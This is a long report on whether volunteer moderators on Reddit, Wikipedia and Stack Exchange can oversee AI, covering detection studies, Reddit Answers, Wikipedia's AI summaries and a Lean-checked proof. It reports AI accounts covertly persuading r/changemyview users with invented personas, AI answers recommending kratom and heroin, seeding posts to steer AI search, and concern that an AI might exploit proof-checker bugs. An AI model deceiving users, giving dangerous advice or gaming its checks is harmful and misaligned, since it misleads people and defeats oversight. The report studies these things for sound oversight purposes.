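# Volunteer community moderators as overseers of AI on online platforms

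## Volunteer moderators, platform AI and what oversight requires

Volunteer community moderators are unpaid users of a website who have special powers to remove content or restrict accounts in one part of it. Three large sites depend on them: Reddit, a network of discussion forums; Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that anyone may edit; and Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, its best-known site, for programmers. Many moderators look after a domain community, which is organised around a subject and its standards, such as a medical forum or a group of editors who maintain chemistry articles. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, language models (programs that learn to write by training on large amounts of text) have begun to write, summarise and moderate in the same places. This raises the question of whether the people who already hold human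 contributors to a field's standards could also hold language models to them.

The idea of volunteer moderators overseeing AI is worth taking seriously partly because standards vary so much between online communities. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 Reddit communities, about thirteen per community. No central team could know what a good answer looks like in each of them. Reddit more or less conceded this in a 2024 filing with the state of California, where it called self-moderation by communities "the most scalable solution we've seen". Self-moderation is also cheap for Reddit, which does not pay for it. But the volunteers' record is in moderating posts written by people, and they were given their powers before the AI arrived.

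### Who the volunteers are

A user who creates a subreddit, Reddit's name for a single forum, automatically becomes its only moderator and can then invite others, according to Virtual Curiosities' *Moderator (on Reddit)*. Moderators, who do not have to be elected, write the community's rules, remove posts and ban users, but only within their own subreddit. Reddit says they carry out most community moderation without the company's involvement.

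The user agreement attached to the same filing, in force from September 2024, gives moderators little security. Under the agreement, moderating is "an unofficial, voluntary position" that Reddit may take away "for any reason or no reason". Reddit may also overturn any moderator's decision that it believes is against the interest of Reddit or its community. Platform staff, who are paid employees, would do this. Reddit calls them "admins", which can be confusing because Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers.

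Those administrators are the nearest thing Wikipedia has to moderators. The English edition has roughly 800. An experienced editor can become one through a request for adminship, a public discussion that works much like a vote. Candidates with more than 75% support normally pass, those below 65% fail, and another group of trusted volunteers decides the cases in between. Since a trial in October 2024, editors can also become administrators through elections, which are now scheduled every five months, according to Wikipedia's administrator elections page. Administrators' main tools, according to Wikipedia's policy page on the role, include blocking accounts, deleting pages and protecting pages from editing.

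The tools give administrators no extra say over what an article should contain. Wikipedia's requests for adminship page states that administrators are not the final judges of content disputes, and that their actions are recorded in a public log and can be reversed by any other administrator. Under the procedure on Wikipedia's administrator recall page, a petition with enough signatures obliges an administrator to stand again within thirty days or give up the tools. The Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors with authority over administrators, issues binding rulings, mostly about conduct. Editors settle policy in open discussion, and for larger questions they hold a request for comment, a time-limited debate that anyone may join. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, usually stays out of these decisions, but in 2021 it banned seven mainland Chinese users from all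 its projects and removed the administrator rights of twelve others on Chinese-language projects.

Stack Exchange divides moderation powers between ordinary users and a smaller group of moderators. Ordinary users earn reputation points for useful contributions, and with enough points they can edit other people's posts or help to close questions. Stack Overflow's *Our theory of moderation, re-visited* (2018) points out that outsiders often mistake these users for moderators. The actual moderators have more power. According to Stack Exchange's *Who are the site moderators, and what is their role here?*, users elect them for life, except on some new sites where staff appoint them. Closing or deleting a post normally takes several votes, but a moderator can do either immediately with one vote. Moderators can also lock posts and suspend or delete accounts. The company describes them as "human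 exception handlers" who should do as little as possible, and it directs complaints about them to "meta", the discussion board where each site's users discuss the site itself. A small group of employees also has moderation tools, according to Stack Exchange's guide to recognising staff.

| | Reddit | English Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the role | Create a subreddit or accept an invitation | Request for adminship, or election | Election for life; staff appoint on some new sites |
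| Main powers | Write rules, remove posts, ban users | Delete and protect pages, block accounts | Cast binding votes, lock posts, suspend accounts |
| Who can overrule | Platform staff | Other administrators, the Arbitration Committee, rarely the foundation | Platform staff |
| Where the community settles rules | In each subreddit, where moderators decide | Open discussion, including requests for comment | The site's meta board |

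### The AI they meet

"AI on the platform" covers several different things, and a moderator's reach varies a great deal from one to the next.

The most familiar case is the AI-written post, which a language model produced and a user posted under their own account. A moderator can read and delete it like any other post, but it is harder to tell that AI wrote it. Sarah Gilbert is a researcher who also moderates AskHistorians, a subreddit where experts answer questions about history. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026), she admits that her team has sometimes banned real people it mistook for bots, an error known as a false positive. In a moderator election on a Stack Exchange site for software testers, candidates had to state their stance on AI-generated content and whether they were prepared to deal with it.

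A bot is any account or program that posts or edits automatically, and an AI agent is a bot in which a language model chooses the actions to pursue a goal. Moderators can see an agent's account and posts, and can block it, but they cannot see the instructions its operator gave it or tell whether the same operator runs other accounts.

Moderators also face platform AI, the features that the site itself runs. Reddit has an answer generator, Reddit Answers, and in November 2026 it began to roll out Reddit Reviews, which condenses users' conversations about products into dedicated reviews, as reported in Slashdot's *Reddit Is Turning User Conversations Into AI-Powered Product Reviews* (2026). Moderators' ordinary tools act on posts and accounts, not on generated summaries. A moderator can delete a comment that a summary draws on, and can read the summary as any visitor can, but reading it gives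 little idea of how the system chooses its material. Southern (2026), in *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds*, reports on an audit which found that Reddit's AI search favoured formal, highly upvoted comments and selected language about personal experience less often. In a community of patients, for example, this could leave out what members value most. Reddit also does not have to ask before it adds such a feature, because its user agreement lets it change its services with or without notice.

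AI moderation tools are often platform AI too, because the company builds and runs them, but moderators may control how they are used. Reddit's older Automod looks for words and patterns. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes the company's new Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's rule. Moderators choose whether to use it, and whether it flags suspect posts for their review or removes the posts outright. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities before planning a wider release in late 2026.

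Other automated systems interpret or enforce rules without waiting for a moderator. On an earnings call, Reddit (2025) said it was using AI to interpret subreddit rules for people who want to contribute, so newcomers may learn a community's rules through an AI's interpretation. Reddit also automatically removes some posts when its own systems classify them with high confidence as breaking site-wide policy. A subreddit can therefore have two systems that remove posts automatically, only one of which its moderators configure.

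Outside chatbots that train on a community's pages or quote them, such as ChatGPT, are the furthest from moderators' reach. Gilbert notes that Reddit sells its data to OpenAI. Under the user agreement, everyone who posts grants Reddit a perpetual and irrevocable licence that includes the right to train AI. Moderators are not party to those sales. They can question a chatbot and read its replies one at a time, but deleting a bad comment does not change a model that has already learned from it.

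### What counts as oversight

Oversight of an AI system here means being able to see and judge what the system does, stop or correct it, and have the correction last. Volunteer moderators do several valuable things that resemble oversight but fall short of it.

Moderation is the activity closest to oversight, but it becomes oversight only when an intervention changes the system's later behaviour, for example by permanently banning an agent or changing the settings of an automatic remover. A moderator who deletes an AI-written answer has dealt only with that answer, and the user who pasted it in can use the same model to produce another in seconds.

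Labelling means supplying judgements that someone else uses. Users who flag a bad summary are labelling, and Reddit's voters do the same without intending to. An audit reported by Southern suggests that the AI search favours highly upvoted comments. If so, votes help decide what the AI repeats. But the voters were rating comments in a conversation, and nobody asked them whether an AI should quote those comments as answers. The platform can also change how it weighs votes at any time.

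Consultation means asking moderators for their views without giving them power over the result. A platform may run surveys, set up a moderator council or take comments before a launch, and it may even act on what it hears, but it doesn't have to. Reddit's user agreement, for example, lets the company use people's suggestions and feedback "without compensation or obligation". Volunteers whose objections can delay a launch have some power, so their role goes beyond consultation.

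### The argument and its five premises

Much of the interest in AI and volunteer moderators concerns what AI could do for the moderators. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024), for instance, treats community moderation as one of four areas where language models might improve public forums. The proposal discussed here would instead have the volunteers oversee the models. It can be set out as an argument with five premises, each a condition that the volunteers must meet.

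1. Visibility: for any output that reaches readers in their community, volunteers can find out what it was, where and when it appeared, and what material it drew on.
2. Judgement: they can tell acceptable output from unacceptable by the standards of their field, well enough that their interventions remove more error than they introduce.
3. Power: they can stop or correct the output without asking the platform's permission each time, and the correction stays in force until some known procedure changes it.
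4. Capacity: they have the people, hours and tools to do all this at the speed at which the AI produces, and to keep it up.
5. Accountability: people affected by a decision can learn who made it and why, can contest it before someone else, and can get a bad overseer removed.

If all five hold, the volunteers can oversee that system in that community, but the conclusion extends only that far. The same moderators might fail with a different AI system, and a result from Wikipedia may not apply to Reddit.

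The first three premises unpack the definition of oversight. Capacity is included because an ability that works for ten answers but fails at ten thousand is of little use. Accountability is needed for a different reason. Someone could see, judge and correct an AI system without answering to anyone, but that would move unchecked control from a company to a few strangers and remove most of the appeal of using a community. It is also unclear to whom a volunteer should answer. In *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*, Matias (2016) drew on data from more than 52,000 subreddits and over a dozen interviews, and found that moderators were negotiating the meaning of their role with the platform, their communities and other moderators at the same time.

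The argument needs every premise, so if one fails in a particular case, the argument fails for that case. Visibility fails if readers receive output that no volunteer could have found. Judgement fails if, in a blind test against known answers, the moderators' decisions do not make the material more accurate. Power fails if the same error comes back after a correction or staff quietly reverse the change. The case is harder to judge when staff have the right to overrule volunteers but hardly ever use it, because this makes the volunteers' power precarious without showing that their corrections do not last. A backlog that keeps growing or a steady loss of reviewers would count against capacity. Accountability fails if an ignorant or self-interested overseer can stay in place while the people affected have nowhere to go.

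The list itself could also be wrong. If a community met all five conditions and bad answers still misled its readers as often as before, the list would be missing something necessary, and meeting the five conditions would not amount to oversight.

### One wrong dose

A hypothetical case illustrates the conditions. A parent posts in a medical subreddit to ask how much liquid paracetamol (acetaminophen) to give a feverish child who weighs 12 kilograms. Under the post, the platform shows an AI answer of 5.6 millilitres. At 15 milligrams per kilogram the dose is 180 milligrams, so the answer is correct for a common syrup that contains 160 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. But paracetamol also comes as concentrated drops, with 100 milligrams in each millilitre. If the parent has the drops, 5.6 millilitres contains 560 milligrams, about three times the intended dose.

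Visibility requires that a moderator find out that the answer exists. If the platform generates a new answer for each reader, a moderator who opens the page in the morning may find different wording or no answer at all. The moderator needs a record of the text the parent saw and the comments or outside pages it was based on, along with some idea of how many other people saw it.

The answer is hard to judge because nothing looks wrong. A pharmacist would immediately ask which bottle it was. A moderator who joined to clear out spam might check the multiplication, find it correct and move on. Too much caution also does harm. A moderator who hid every answer containing a number would catch this one, but would also hide many correct ones and leave parents to rely on whatever a stranger replied.

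To have power over an AI answer, a moderator needs a control that acts on the answer itself. Deleting the human comment from which the AI took its figure may not change the answer. The correction also has to last. If another parent asks on Thursday and gets 5.6 millilitres again, with no mention of concentration, the moderator has removed a sentence without fixing the fault.

Moderators' capacity depends partly on how many answers there are and how long each takes to check. If the subreddit receives 400 posts a day, each with an AI answer, and a careful check takes three minutes, checking them all would take 20 hours a day, not counting the work of moderating human posts. Checking only the answers that mention a dose would cut the total considerably, but the parent will still act within minutes, so a review the next morning protects only later readers.

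Suppose a moderator hides the answer in time, but the parent had the ordinary syrup and needed the figure. Accountability requires that the parent can find out who hid the answer and why, and can ask someone else to review the decision. The same applies if a moderator approves the answer and a child receives the triple dose. Under the user agreement, Reddit is not responsible for what moderators do, so the parent is left to seek an explanation from a volunteer who may be publicly identified only by a username.

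## Can moderators recognise and judge AI output?

A moderator checking a suspect answer may want to know whether a language model wrote it or whether it is correct. These are separate tasks, because both historians and language models can describe an event accurately or make mistakes. Authorship matters in communities that want only human posts, such as writing groups whose members come to practise, while correctness matters wherever readers act on what they read. When the platform's own AI produces the text, usually only its correctness is in doubt, because the moderator already knows that a machine wrote it.

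Subject knowledge helps moderators judge whether an answer is correct far more than whether AI wrote it. A pharmacist would question the paracetamol answer whoever wrote it, but pharmacy training does little to help them tell whether a fluent paragraph came from a colleague or a chatbot. It can help when the text contains an error that no knowledgeable person would make, but such errors become rarer as models improve.

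### What moderators look for

For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Together they moderated more than 100 subreddits, ranging from fewer than ten members to over 32 million. All the moderators came from communities that restricted AI content, so they were more worried about it than the average moderator.

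Twelve of the fifteen moderators looked for patterns in the text, such as stock phrases. Six checked the account behind it for signs such as a sudden change in prose style. Four compared the post with how regulars in that subreddit usually write. Only four mentioned using their knowledge of the subject. One of them, a moderator of the art forum r/museum, explained that a previously unknown French academic painter of the 16th century would seem suspicious, because the canon of such painters is largely settled.

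Six moderators also pasted suspect posts into commercial AI detectors but had little faith in them. One tool labelled every poem as AI. Several moderators therefore took their time before deciding. A moderator of r/changemyview, a debating forum, said the team always tried to talk to the user. Another, from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, described watching a suspect account for a while before banning it.

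The paper's title comes from a moderator of r/news who said that the team removed the obvious cases but had to be missing a lot. Most of the other moderators were confident in their methods, and Lloyd and colleagues were concerned that they seemed unaware of possible bias. The moderators probably couldn't tell how accurate they were, because moderators seldom find out whether a post they removed was written by AI, and nobody finds out about AI-written posts that no one suspected. Seven moderators said they saw less AI content after their community made a rule against it, which could mean that people had stopped posting it or had started to disguise it.

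### Tests with known answers

Some people can detect AI text very well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of AI-written articles and wrongly flagged only 3.3% of human ones. Four people who did not use them for writing did about as well as guessing, catching 56.7% and wrongly flagging 52.5%, and tended to attribute anything in a neutral tone to AI. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), frequent users of language models were 87.6% accurate over about 9,000 examples in several languages.

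Both studies called these frequent users "experts", but their expertise was in language models, not in the subjects of the texts. A physician who never uses a chatbot might well do no better than chance, while a moderator who joined to remove spam and uses one every day might do very well. Both tests date from early 2025, and at least the first used whole articles, which offer more clues than a three-line comment. Models have improved since then, though people have also had more practice at reading their output.

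*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied r/RealOrAI, where people guess whether images and videos are genuine. Some users post items whose origin they already know and privately send the answer to a bot, which publishes it after twelve hours with a summary of the community's opinion. On 285 such posts, the community was right 72.3% of the time, compared with the 58% it would have scored by calling every item real.

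Members wrongly judged 55 of the 166 real items to be AI, and they missed 24 of the 119 AI items. Over the year they became more likely to recognise AI but also more likely to mistake real items for AI, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Where at least four people gave explicit reasons, the majority was right 85% of the time, although this is based on only 27 posts. These results are for pictures and may not hold for text.

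### The hidden accounts on r/changemyview

A more realistic test took place without the moderators' knowledge. On r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, and the rules forbid undisclosed AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran 34 AI accounts there to see how persuasive language models could be. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses a released archive of 1,532 of the accounts' comments. 404 Media reported a total of more than 1,700 in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

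For each post, the system generated sixteen possible replies, had a language model pick the best in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, another model first guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the system could tailor the reply to them. The system posted comments written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

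The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, who wrote to them on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. They told their community on 26 April, in the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025). Two of the fifteen people Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in 2023 were moderators of r/changemyview, and both were in the group least concerned about AI.

The moderators could have missed the 1,532 comments without being careless, because the comments were spread over 1,515 discussions and a reader would rarely meet two together. Jaidka and Ahmed, who had the whole archive, found that three-quarters of the comments appealed to outside sources and almost two-thirds to personal experience, a mix that differed markedly from human arguments on the same forum. A moderator reading one comment could not have seen that pattern. Subject knowledge would not have helped much either, because an invented story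 of an assault contains no error for an expert to catch.

This was as much a lack of information as a failure of judgement. Moderators could read every comment but could not find out whether AI had written it. Reddit had more information than they did. A spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Its automatic spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The other 13 were still active when the moderators published the account names. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit did not know about the experiment until it was over.

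The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to apologise and oppose publication. The university's ethics commission replied that it had no legal authority to prevent publication. It had formally warned the lead researcher, and it promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before an experiment starts. It also passed on the researchers' view that the bot "did little harm". Reddit banned the remaining accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

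### Why good detectors still accuse people

Suppose a subreddit receives 1,000 posts, of which 5% are AI-written. A reviewer catches 90% of the AI-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. The reviewer flags 45 of the 50 AI posts and about 48 of the 950 human posts. About half of the flagged posts are therefore human-written, even though the reviewer is right about roughly 95% of all posts.

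In general, if a share *p* of posts is AI-written, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of human posts, the proportion of flagged posts that are human is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

When *p* is small, there are so many human posts that even a low error rate produces many false positives. The 5% in the example is realistic, since Gilbert cites an estimate of about 5% AI content on Reddit and as much as 40% on LinkedIn. The table applies the formula to both figures and to the two groups from the 2025 detection test.

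| Reviewer | AI-written posts per 1,000 | AI posts caught | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| Frequent users of language models | 50 | 46 | 31 | 40% |
| People who do not write with them | 50 | 28 | 499 | 95% |
| Worked example, with far more AI | 400 | 360 | 30 | 8% |

Moderators often start from users' reports rather than inspecting posts at random, and if users mostly reported real AI posts, far fewer of the flags would be mistaken. AskHistorians does get AI-powered bots, but in Gilbert's experience they are rarely the ones users accuse. The accused are often real people with expertise, and one was a famous historian who had contributed for a long time.

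According to Gilbert, the accusations also fall unevenly, often on people learning English, especially in former Commonwealth countries, and on people with disabilities. This fits the detection test, in which inexperienced readers mistook a neutral tone for a sign of AI. Someone who learned formal English at school will write that way in every post, so they may be accused repeatedly.

AskHistorians permits some uses of AI. One of its moderators told Lloyd and colleagues that it would be perfectly acceptable for an expert on German history to write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it. Even a perfect AI detector would flag that acceptable answer. AskHistorians deletes public accusations of AI use and lets anyone its moderators flag appeal, but Gilbert has still seen people withdraw from the community after a false accusation. Stack Exchange's management also cited false positives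 in 2023 when it restricted what its moderators could do about AI answers.

An appeal is most useful when it brings in new evidence. If a second reviewer had the same error rates as the first but made different mistakes, a second look at the flagged posts would cut the 47 or 48 false positives to two or three, but would also let four or five AI posts back in. A second reviewer who distrusts the same formal prose would repeat the first one's mistakes. Drafts, account history and a conversation about the answer can help. Subject knowledge is some help with detection here, because a historian can ask a follow-up question that only someone who had read the sources could easily answer, although the person could paste that question into a chatbot too.

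### Agreeing on what is acceptable

A community can avoid much of this trouble by judging the post regardless of who or what wrote it. AskHistorians already removes any answer that is not thorough. Telling someone their answer is too thin is less insulting than calling them a machine, and moderators only have to judge the history correctly. But this assumes moderators agree on what makes an answer acceptable.

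The best evidence on how often moderators agree comes from Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*. They collected five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, with 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposing actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of actions. Trolling and harassment, where the decision may depend on what the user intended, made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones. Formatting violations were rarely disputed.

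Almost half of the actions in disputed cases were in cases involving a bot. When a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, the bot had usually removed a comment and the human immediately restored it. One filter deleted a comment containing "entrenched" because the word matched "tren", a term on a list meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics. Such disputes are about crude software and reveal little about human judgement. When two human moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had on average moderated for 51 days longer. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experienced moderators correct newer ones, though it could also mean that newer moderators hesitate to overrule their seniors.

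The one-in-seven figure does not measure how often two moderators would disagree if they judged the same post independently. Many cases probably count as undisputed only because nobody reviewed them again. The logs also come mostly from political and controversial subreddits and end when ChatGPT was released. Moderators of a chemistry forum might agree more often about whether an answer is right, but these data do not show whether they would.

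Alipour and colleagues also asked six language models to decide 24,000 of the cases, half of them disputed, meaning that human moderators had disagreed with one another. Each model saw the comment and the subreddit's description and rules. The score combined how many decisions of each kind a model identified and how often it was right, so random guessing would earn about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed cases and 0.51, barely better than guessing, on disputed ones.

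This does not show that AI cannot moderate. The six models were smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, and they judged each comment without seeing the conversation around it. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs only because moderators had put an entire discussion under review, which no one could tell from a single comment. The models were also scored against whatever the last moderator did with each comment, so a low score means that a model often disagreed with those moderators, who may have been wrong.

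Other users' reactions are a poor substitute for a moderator who knows the subject. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined how people come to treat AI-generated legal advice as credible enough to act on, using 153 Reddit posts and 5,341 reactions. Readers can find legal advice convincing without checking it against the law. Some of the favourable posts may also have been spam or disguised advertising, which would make AI advice look more successful than it was.

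### Judging a system that knows more

The cases so far assume that the moderator knows at least as much as the AI, which is no longer a safe assumption. An example from mathematics shows what people can do when the AI knows more. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. At one line a second, without sleep, a person would need more than six months to read it. Lean's users and maintainers certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

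They did this by dividing the job into four checks. First, they confirmed that the hypothesis had been stated correctly in Lean, relying on an expert-vetted statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Finally, several separately written programs checked the proof itself. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these programs accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes when Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran it. He used an AI coding tool, Claude Code, to run his checks, but nobody had to trust it, since others could repeat the work.

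The programs that check proofs can have bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding these bugs during 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless asked to, but he wrote a checker that is mathematically proven never to accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

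Human judgement is still needed to check that Lean code states the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to a casual reader. It states that no natural numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, so a computer could accept every line without checking the main result.

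Volunteers can oversee a system that far outperforms them if its work is much easier to check than to produce, and if the checking left to people is small enough to do carefully. In mathematics, people may need to check only a few lines, although for some theorems they must check several thousand.

Medicine has no equivalent to Lean. Nobody can specify exactly what counts as a good answer for a particular feverish child and have a program confirm that an answer qualifies. Software can check some pieces, such as a multiplication or whether a cited paper exists. In the paracetamol example, it would have passed the arithmetic without checking which bottle the parent had. Much as with the faulty version of Fermat's theorem, a machine can check the working perfectly while the error lies in the question. Two competent doctors may also disagree in good faith about treatment, so a second opinion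 does not settle the matter as a second proof checker can.

Without a mechanical check, a moderator's usefulness depends on how good the AI already is. A moderator might, for example, hide 60% of wrong medical answers and mistakenly hide 3% of correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the moderator hides 120 wrong answers and 24 correct ones, which is clearly worthwhile. If the AI improves until only 20 are wrong, the same moderator, with the same skill, hides 12 wrong answers and 29 correct ones.

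That trade-off could still be justified, because a triple dose does much more harm than a missing answer. But it would make sense for moderators to step in mainly where they are very likely to be right, for example when an answer gives a dose without a concentration, cites a source that does not exist or breaks the community's own rules. To learn which errors they catch reliably, they would need to find out whether their past decisions were right. On r/RealOrAI the answer arrives after twelve hours, but in a medical subreddit the parent may never come back to say what happened.

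## Who can switch off a platform's own AI feature

Two disputes in 2025 tested whether volunteers can remove a platform's own AI features. Reddit's moderators found that they could not remove Reddit Answers, the company's AI answer generator, from their communities, even after it had recommended dangerous drugs. Wikipedia's editors objected to a plan for AI summaries of articles, and the Wikimedia Foundation paused the plan within ten days.

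### Kratom in a medical subreddit

In October 2025 a healthcare worker noticed links labelled "Related Answers" below a post in r/familymedicine. One led to an AI-generated page on managing pain without opioids. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that the page suggested kratom, a plant extract that US regulators warn can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) reproduces the worker's complaint that the first post the page cited urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take kratom in high doses.

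The headlines about heroin came from a separate test, in which the worker asked Reddit Answers directly about the drug's medical uses. One answer warned about addiction and linked to help with recovery, but another linked to a post by someone who said heroin had saved their life and controlled their chronic pain. A question about fever in newborns brought some accurate and some potentially dangerous advice, according to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin for pain*.

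The AI appeared both beneath a medical community's own posts and in a search tool that anyone could use elsewhere on Reddit. The worker was especially worried about the links, because readers could easily take them for advice that r/familymedicine endorsed.

The worker complained in a moderation subreddit, and several moderators, particularly from health communities, replied that they could not turn the feature off or flag a bad answer. Their tools did not work on the AI's links. They also might not be able to delete the kratom post, because Reddit Answers draws on the whole site, including communities they do not moderate.

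Within days, a Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that Related Answers on sensitive topics would no longer appear on the pages where people read conversations. Engadget asked which topics this covered but had received no reply when it published. The moderators of r/familymedicine were not reassured, and kept an announcement about the feature at the top of their page telling users "to disregard anything it says".

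The company's fix was better than a local switch in that it also covered communities whose moderators had never noticed the problem. But the moderators had to ask for it, they don't know exactly what it covers, and staff can undo it, so moderators still have less power than oversight requires.

### Still no opt-out

As of late 2026, Reddit does not appear to offer moderators a way to keep Reddit Answers off their communities' pages. The company's changelogs from March to October, collected in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), list no such setting, although they show Reddit bringing AI summaries to more of the site. In June Reddit expanded a test that highlights product names in users' conversations and opens an AI summary when a reader taps one. In September it planned to test an "Ask" tab for AI answers in search results, and in October it began testing labels on trending posts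 that lead to an AI summary.

Reddit does give moderators control over other features. Before it opened video comments to everyone in June, it gave moderators time to decide who could post them in their communities. In March, it began showing small, growing subreddits in the feeds of larger related ones, and moderators can opt their communities out (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Reddit includes every community by default, though, and several moderators objected that it should have asked first. Reddit could probably build a switch for Reddit Answers too, so the lack of one looks like a product decision.

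Moderators can still influence the material the AI draws on. The moderators of r/Biohackers, a forum about self-experimentation, believed that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were writing posts designed to turn up in AI answers, so they restricted those subjects to weekly threads (Tech Newsday, *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, 2026). This may give sellers fewer chances to plant material, but it also restricts members with honest questions about hormones.

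A more drastic option would be to make the whole community private, since Reddit Answers excludes private communities. That would also shut out the public, and moderators can no longer do it at will, as Tech.co's *Reddit Moderators Rebel Against a New Anti-Protest Policy* explains.

### What an opt-out could achieve

An opt-out could either keep AI answers off a community's pages or keep the community's posts out of AI answers. The healthcare worker wanted the first kind for medical and mental health subreddits. It would have removed the kratom link from r/familymedicine, but anyone who typed the same question into Reddit's search could still have received the same advice.

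Keeping a community's posts out of Reddit Answers would probably change its answers less than moderators might hope. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) took 10,000 questions from posts in 20 advice communities and put each to Reddit Answers three times. A typical answer drew on about seven communities, and only 17.7% of the retrieved posts came from the community where the question arose (15.7% for smaller communities). If one of these communities withdrew its posts, Reddit Answers could still answer its members' questions using posts from other communities. If a medical community withdrew, the answers could even get worse, because the AI would lose the doctors' posts and keep those of strangers.

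The AI would rarely pass on a warning from the moderators either. Goyal and colleagues compared otherwise similar comments within the same discussion and found that the odds of selection were about a hundredth as high for comments that moderators had marked as official. For pinned comments, the odds were about a twentieth as high, though that estimate is very imprecise. Many official comments are presumably reminders of the rules, which don't belong in an answer about back pain. But a doctor who pins a correction beneath a post recommending kratom cannot count on the AI to include it.

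Even reporting a bad answer is hard, because the same question does not always bring the same answer. Two attempts a few hours apart retrieved an identical set of posts only 41.8% of the time for questions from large communities, and 24.6% for those from smaller ones. Staff who try to reproduce a bad answer reported by a moderator may therefore see a sensible one.

### The summaries Wikipedia did not get

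The Wikimedia Foundation had a reasonable case for summaries, because many Wikipedia articles are long and written well above the average adult's reading level, and volunteers had produced simpler versions in only a few languages. According to Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause*, the Foundation's project, Simple Article Summaries, used Aya, a Cohere model that anyone can download. A reader would click to open a short version of the article, labeled "unverified" to show that no editor had checked it.

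The label was supposed to change to "verified" once editors had a way to check the summaries. But *Simple Article Summaries*, the Foundation's page about the project on MediaWiki, left how editors might change the text to a later experiment. Wikipedia was therefore preparing to show readers AI text that editors could not rewrite the way they can normally rewrite any sentence in the encyclopedia.

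News reports differ on whether the trial had started. Whitwam (2025) wrote in *"Yuck": Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt* that testing had begun within the previous week. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* described both an experiment that had shown summaries to users and a two-week trial that the Foundation was going to launch.

The project page describes two tests, which explains most of the confusion. From 4 to 17 December 2024, people who had installed a particular browser extension could see summaries on some English Wikipedia articles. The summaries appeared 10,198 times and readers opened them 825 times, or about 8%. Of 101 responses to a question about whether the summary was useful, about three-quarters were positive. The second test, which caused the row, was planned for June 2025 and was to let a small percentage of readers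 on the mobile site choose to see summaries. Heise's *Wikipedia* also describes this test as still to come when the Foundation called a halt, so it had almost certainly not begun.

The Foundation announced its plans on 2 June in Wikipedia's forum for technical discussion. Several editors replied "yuck". One predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation", while others pointed to AI's errors or complained that they had heard about the project too late.

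The Foundation had consulted some editors. Participants in a 2024 session at Wikimania, the annual conference for volunteers on Wikipedia and its sister projects, had seen potential in machine-generated material but preferred to have some editorial control over it. Their favourable response did not predict how editors at large would react.

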